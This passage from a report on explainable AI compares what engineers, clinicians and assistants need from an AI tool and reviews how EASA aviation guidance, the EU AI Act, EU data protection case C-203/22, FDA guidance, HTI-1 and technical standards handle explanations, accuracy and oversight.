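| Time available | Hours or days | Minutes | Seconds |
| Test of success | Finds planted faults without many false alarms | Follows right advice and overrules wrong advice | Takes the right action, including when the tool is wrong or unsuitable |

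The columns describe kinds of work, and people will move between them. A dermatologist who reviews the clinic's missed cancers at the end of the month needs the error rates in the first column. An assistant who reports the yellow lamp is doing a small part of the engineer's job, so she needs an easy way to report it.

### Adapting the system or training the user

A clinic can adapt an AI tool to its staff or train the staff to use the tool as it is. New employees can use an adapted screen from their first day, and the clinic keeps it when they leave. But each version needs its own testing, and colleagues who see different screens may struggle to discuss a case. Adapting the screen also requires guessing what each user knows, and a job title is weak evidence of that.

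Letting users choose the version avoids having to guess which one suits them. In another of Hood's experiments, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at a US intelligence agency counted errors in texts with help from an AI. Half could choose between a simple and a detailed display, and 68% of those picked the simple one. Whichever version they chose, they did about as well as the people Hood assigned to the detailed display. Of those with a choice, 89% finished, compared with 45% of those assigned to the detailed display.

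The dropout rate makes the accuracy comparison hard to interpret, because the people who kept going without a choice may have been unusually diligent. Offering a choice may also lead to what Ziadeh and Knoche call *customisation bias*, in which people trust a system too much because they feel that its output reflects their own input. More control and detail also mean more work, and overloaded users may accept everything the AI recommends or stop using it altogether. Ziadeh and Knoche say researchers don't yet know why users do one rather than the other.

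Training has a mixed record too. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a tutorial, and few could describe the charts correctly afterwards. The professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed preferred to learn by changing inputs, trying unusual cases and asking the developers directly. One had learned more about a complicated modelling topic from a stranger on YouTube than from anyone else. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails as much as how it works.

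Practice on known mistakes could be especially useful for the assistant, because the skin tool misses only about 4 cancers in every 1,000 referred lesions. At 1,000 lesions a year, it would take her two and a half years to see about 10 misses. She could see that many in an hour by practising on 40 old photographs that included 10 missed cancers. Her trainer would have to explain that misses are much rarer in everyday work, or she might stop trusting the tool when it's right.

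She still wouldn't learn to judge a mole's border in that hour. A sensible division is to train people in what they can learn in a few hours, such as recognising a bad photograph or a lesion on the sole of the foot, and to adapt the system where the knowledge they lack takes years to acquire.

A simplified screen may leave out something that should change the decision. For example, NICE's committee asked for a health professional to review every case in which the patient has black or brown skin. The assistant doesn't need to know the statistics behind this, but her screen should show "second read needed" for these patients. If it shows the same green light as for everyone else, the simplification has removed a safeguard.

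Simple displays can also seem more dependable than they are, as did the robot that only announced its moves. A clinic could test for this by giving assistants old cases in which the detail left out of the simple screen mattered, such as lesions outside the tool's scope, and comparing how many patients they would have sent home using the simple screen and the full one.

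## What laws and standards require for each audience

The law contains little about what an AI tool should show each type of user, such as an engineer, a dermatologist or an assistant. Most rules cover what the tool's developer must tell a regulator or the organisation that buys it. Aviation has gone furthest in setting out what different users need, although its AI rules are still in draft.

### Engineers, investigators and pilots

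The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, 2024), EASA lists the objectives it expects companies to meet before it approves their AI systems. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can already refer to it when assessing a project.

One set of objectives is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The company must identify everyone in this group who needs an explanation, and their expected training and skills (EXP-01). It must then determine what each person needs to know, for example whether the model still has a bias or behaves in unintended ways (EXP-02).

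Under EXP-03, the company should document its explanation methods. For image networks, EASA's examples include saliency maps, a kind of heat map. Some saliency methods failed the scrambling test by Adebayo and colleagues, so a company could pick a method from EASA's list and still produce a map that reveals little about its model. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

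Investigators also need a record of what happened. Under EXP-09, the recorded data should let them reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs before an accident, and identify when communication between the system and the crew got worse. On an aircraft, the memory holding this data has to survive a crash. If the model hasn't changed since, engineers can run it again on the same inputs and alter them one at a time to investigate why the system acted as it did, which the recording alone doesn't show.

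EASA's second set of objectives covers *operational explainability*, for people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. How much explanation they need depends on what the AI does. A display that only points out nearby aircraft needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit rules require. A recommendation about where to divert a flight does need further explanation, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow it. A fully autonomous system has no end user, so EASA asks for no explanation during operation.

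Under EXP-12, users should be able to use an explanation to assess whether a decision is appropriate. This fits the maze experiments, where explanations helped people when they made an answer easy to check. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. If the sources aren't given, two pilots might unknowingly rely on different weather data.

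### How much detail, and when

EXP-13 ties the level of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. EASA's guidance says a novice may need advice or detailed information to follow a suggestion that an experienced user would understand without it. In an emergency, all users need a short explanation because there is no time to absorb a long one.

EASA's novice is probably someone like a newly qualified pilot, who knows how to fly and can use the extra detail. A rule that gave all novices more detail would not work for the clinic assistant, who needs a simple instruction.

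EASA's reasoning about trust is harder to defend. The agency says that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while those who don't may want more information before they accept its decision. If designers followed this literally, the people most likely to over-rely on the system would get the least information to check it with. EASA does say that trust has many other causes, and that a warning about a malfunction shouldn't increase it. Even so, it would be safer to base the level of detail on how reliable the system is in the current situation than on how much the user trusts it.

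Users should also be able to ask for more explanation (EXP-16) and, where the system allows customisation, change the level of detail (EXP-14). If an AI system is about to lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. When there is no time for explanations, the system can give them afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system usually behaves and work out its reasons for themselves, which EASA calls *latent explainability*.

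### Confidence in the cockpit

EASA also wants the system to indicate the confidence level of its output (EXP-04) and to monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level (EXP-07). The system must check that its inputs resemble the conditions it was designed for (EXP-05). Training and instructions must include procedures for users to follow when these checks raise a warning (EXP-18), and users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

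The last two objectives would suit the clinic assistant, who needs an instruction with every warning.

None of these objectives sets a numerical level of confidence. EASA's section on *surrogate models*, which imitate slower physical simulations, calls calibration important but defines a calibrated model as one that "produces calibrated probabilities". This definition is circular, so an engineer would need a better one to test whether a model is calibrated.

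Other parts of aviation safety guidance call for numerical limits. Under LM-04, a separate objective in the concept paper, the company should provide quantifiable limits on how much worse its model might perform on new data. For large aeroplanes, EASA's existing guidance also sets targets for whole aircraft systems. Failures that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and those that moderately reduce safety less than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

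Testing alone can support only the second target. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a company would need about 300,000 hours of independent testing without a failure to claim the second target at 95% confidence, and about 3 billion hours to claim the first. Because the targets apply to the whole system, a company can also rely on a conventional backup that takes over when the AI fails. It would then have to show that the AI and the backup are unlikely to fail together.

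### The one-sentence objective

In objective EXP-17, EASA says only that the company "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". This is its nearest equivalent to NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. EASA suggests ways to meet most of the neighbouring objectives, but not this one.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), from a British project on air traffic control, describes a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents direct aircraft. The agents explain their plans verbally, and the simulation can also display the plans in a form like the strips controllers use to track flights. People then assess the agents' planning much as they would assess a trainee's, and the project regards this as a natural way to check whether the explanations are valid.

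Experienced controllers could spot a bad plan, but it is less clear whether they could spot a convincing but false explanation of a good one. The simulation also logs what each agent does. If an agent says it will turn one aircraft to keep it away from another, researchers could check whether it makes the turn, then remove the second aircraft and see whether the agent still makes it. This test would give much stronger evidence than a controller's approval.

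### Turning the aviation guidance into rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The rules would turn the concept paper's ideas into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

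In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes operational explainability as a key element of the proposal, so that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's safety functions can be, and ban safety-related systems from learning while in use. Companies would have to update their models offline through a documented process. The ban would also help investigators be surer that they are testing the model that was running at the time of an accident.

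The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that black-box systems whose decision-making people can't understand or trace are unsuitable for these uses. Rudin's position is similar. EASA's concept paper, by contrast, accepts neural networks and acknowledges that its development process may not make their inner workings transparent enough.

EASA also told Halldale that a second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. That proposal would determine what changes for pilots, controllers and others whose work already has its own rules. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but doesn't mention a second proposal.

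In June 2026, EASA (2026) released *Proposed Issue 03* of the concept paper for comment, extending the guidance to advanced automation in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. In the September paper, EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that simply placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that regulators ask companies whether the role they expect people to play is realistic in abnormal conditions.

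### The clinic and the patient under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and sets its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that decide who gets credit or form part of a medical device. Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that supplies a system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. If the invented clinic were in the EU, it would be the deployer.

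*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is closer to what NIST calls interpretability than to an account of the system's calculations. The instructions for use must also be clear and comprehensible to deployers. However, the deployer is the whole clinic, so the clinic may have to rewrite instructions that the engineer understands before the assistant can understand them.

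The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, according to *Article 13*, a copy of the legal text. DERM's 94% was its sensitivity. If 6% of referrals were cancers, a program that cleared every patient would have an overall accuracy of 94% while catching no cancers. The Act would require that program's provider to say what the 94% measured, but the clinic's staff would have to understand why that measure was useless. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 also requires information on performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

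Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. A single threshold would make little sense for both exam marking and cancer screening, but without one, providers have to argue for their own.

Article 14 covers the people who oversee a system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since people who know about over-reliance can still over-rely. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. An assistant in her second week would be unlikely to qualify, so the clinic would need to train her extensively or find someone else who could overrule the tool.

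Article 86 gives people affected by a decision their own right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, people can ask about the AI's role in decisions with a serious effect, and about the main elements of the decision. The firm calls the explanation "detailed", but a clear and meaningful explanation needn't be detailed. The right applies to a list of uses that includes credit scoring but leaves out most medical devices. A patient whose melanoma the skin tool missed would therefore probably have to rely on other laws to get an explanation.

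Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the amended text.

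The late arrival of *harmonised standards* was a main reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and released a first draft, on quality management, for formal public comment that October. Until standards on accuracy, transparency and human oversight are in place, companies have to decide for themselves what words like "appropriate" require.

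### A customer refused a phone contract

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

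The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to get the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, which someone with access to the system can check. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got a loan with an income of €2,300 a month instead of €1,900. An inspector can enter the higher figure and see whether the system approves the loan. The applicant can't do this herself, but the court also ruled that if a company claims its method is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much to pass on.

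The explanation doesn't have to include the system's error rate. The applicant could learn that a higher income would have changed the result without learning how often the lender wrongly refuses people like her. The right also applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A patient might have a claim if the skin tool sends them home without human review, but would have a weaker case if their dermatologist makes the decision.

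### Doctors in the United States

In the US, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to healthcare professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

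The skin tool couldn't use this exemption, because another condition rules out software that analyses medical images. A program that worked from the dermatologist's own entries, like the scorecard, would meet that condition but would still have to meet the others. The exemption also covers only software intended for healthcare professionals, so a version for patients at home wouldn't qualify.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that this software give doctors a plain-language description of how the algorithm works, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical tests. That may not be enough for a doctor to review an individual recommendation. For example, a dermatologist could read that a network was trained on 100,000 photographs and still be unable to tell whether it was right about a particular patient's mole.

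For AI that does count as a medical device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals, break results down by relevant patient groups, and write instructions their intended users can understand. The draft sets no general limit on errors. For each device, the company proposes what it needs to show, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough.

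The health department's separate HTI-1 rule, issued in 2024, requires certified electronic health record systems to let users see up to 31 facts about the predictive models their developers supply. These include what a model is for, when not to use it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. For some of the most important facts, such as the results of tests on outside data, the developer may instead tell users that no information is available.

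In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. The proposal doesn't change the law unless the department issues a final rule, but it shows how quickly this kind of disclosure can lose official support. Losing the list would probably affect the engineer more than the dermatologist, who has little time to read 31 entries about each model.

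### Technical standards

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification published in 2025, describes objectives and methods for making AI systems explainable. DIN, Germany's standards body, provides a contents list that appears to belong to this document and includes an entry on the intended audience's expertise. The specification may help a company plan its explanations, but it is guidance and doesn't set a minimum standard they must meet.

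IEEE 7001, published in 2021 by a professional body for engineers, is more specific. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It also divides users into non-experts, domain experts and "superusers", who are closer to the clinic's engineer.

For users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system works, level 3 requires a way to ask why it has just done something, and level 4 requires a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. An inspector can easily check whether a system has these functions, but checking whether its answers are true takes more work, because a "why?" button could produce a convincing but false explanation.

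### What an inspector could test

| Rule | Who receives an explanation | Who receives accuracy information | Numerical error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Engineers, authorities and investigators; separately, pilots and other end users | Authorities; end users through confidence indications and warnings | Asks for quantified limits, but the company's safety assessment determines the target |
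| EU AI Act | Deployers and overseers; people affected by certain decisions | Deployers, through the instructions | No general number |
| EU data protection law (C-203/22) | The person affected by an automated decision | Nobody specifically | No |
| FDA guidance | Healthcare professionals and other intended users | The FDA and users | No general number |
| US health-IT rule (HTI-1) | Users of certified record systems | The same users, where figures exist | No |
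| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Depends on the audience the company chooses | Not its main subject | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, each with its own scale | Not its main subject | No |

The easiest requirements to test are that something be present, such as logs, an accuracy figure in the instructions or an override button on the screen. An inspector can check for these in an afternoon. She can also test the accuracy figure if she has enough fresh cases with known answers. But testing cannot show whether 94% accuracy is "appropriate", because that is a value judgement.

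Rules about people can be tested too, though regulators rarely explain how. A clinic could plant wrong outputs among real ones to see whether overseers can override a system when they should. If staff caught all 59 independent planted errors, the clinic could claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind. A company could test whether novices understand an explanation by asking them what they would do next, which would be far more informative than a lawyer's opinion that the wording is clear.

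None of these rules requires a guarantee for each individual patient, which is impossible without extra assumptions. Their most difficult requirement is that explanations be true. Researchers have no general test for whether an explanation is faithful, which may be why EASA suggests no way to meet EXP-17. Companies could make that objective testable by giving narrower reasons. If a flight assistant's stated reason for rejecting an airport is that the crosswind was too strong, an inspector can lower the crosswind in a simulator and see whether the recommendation changes.
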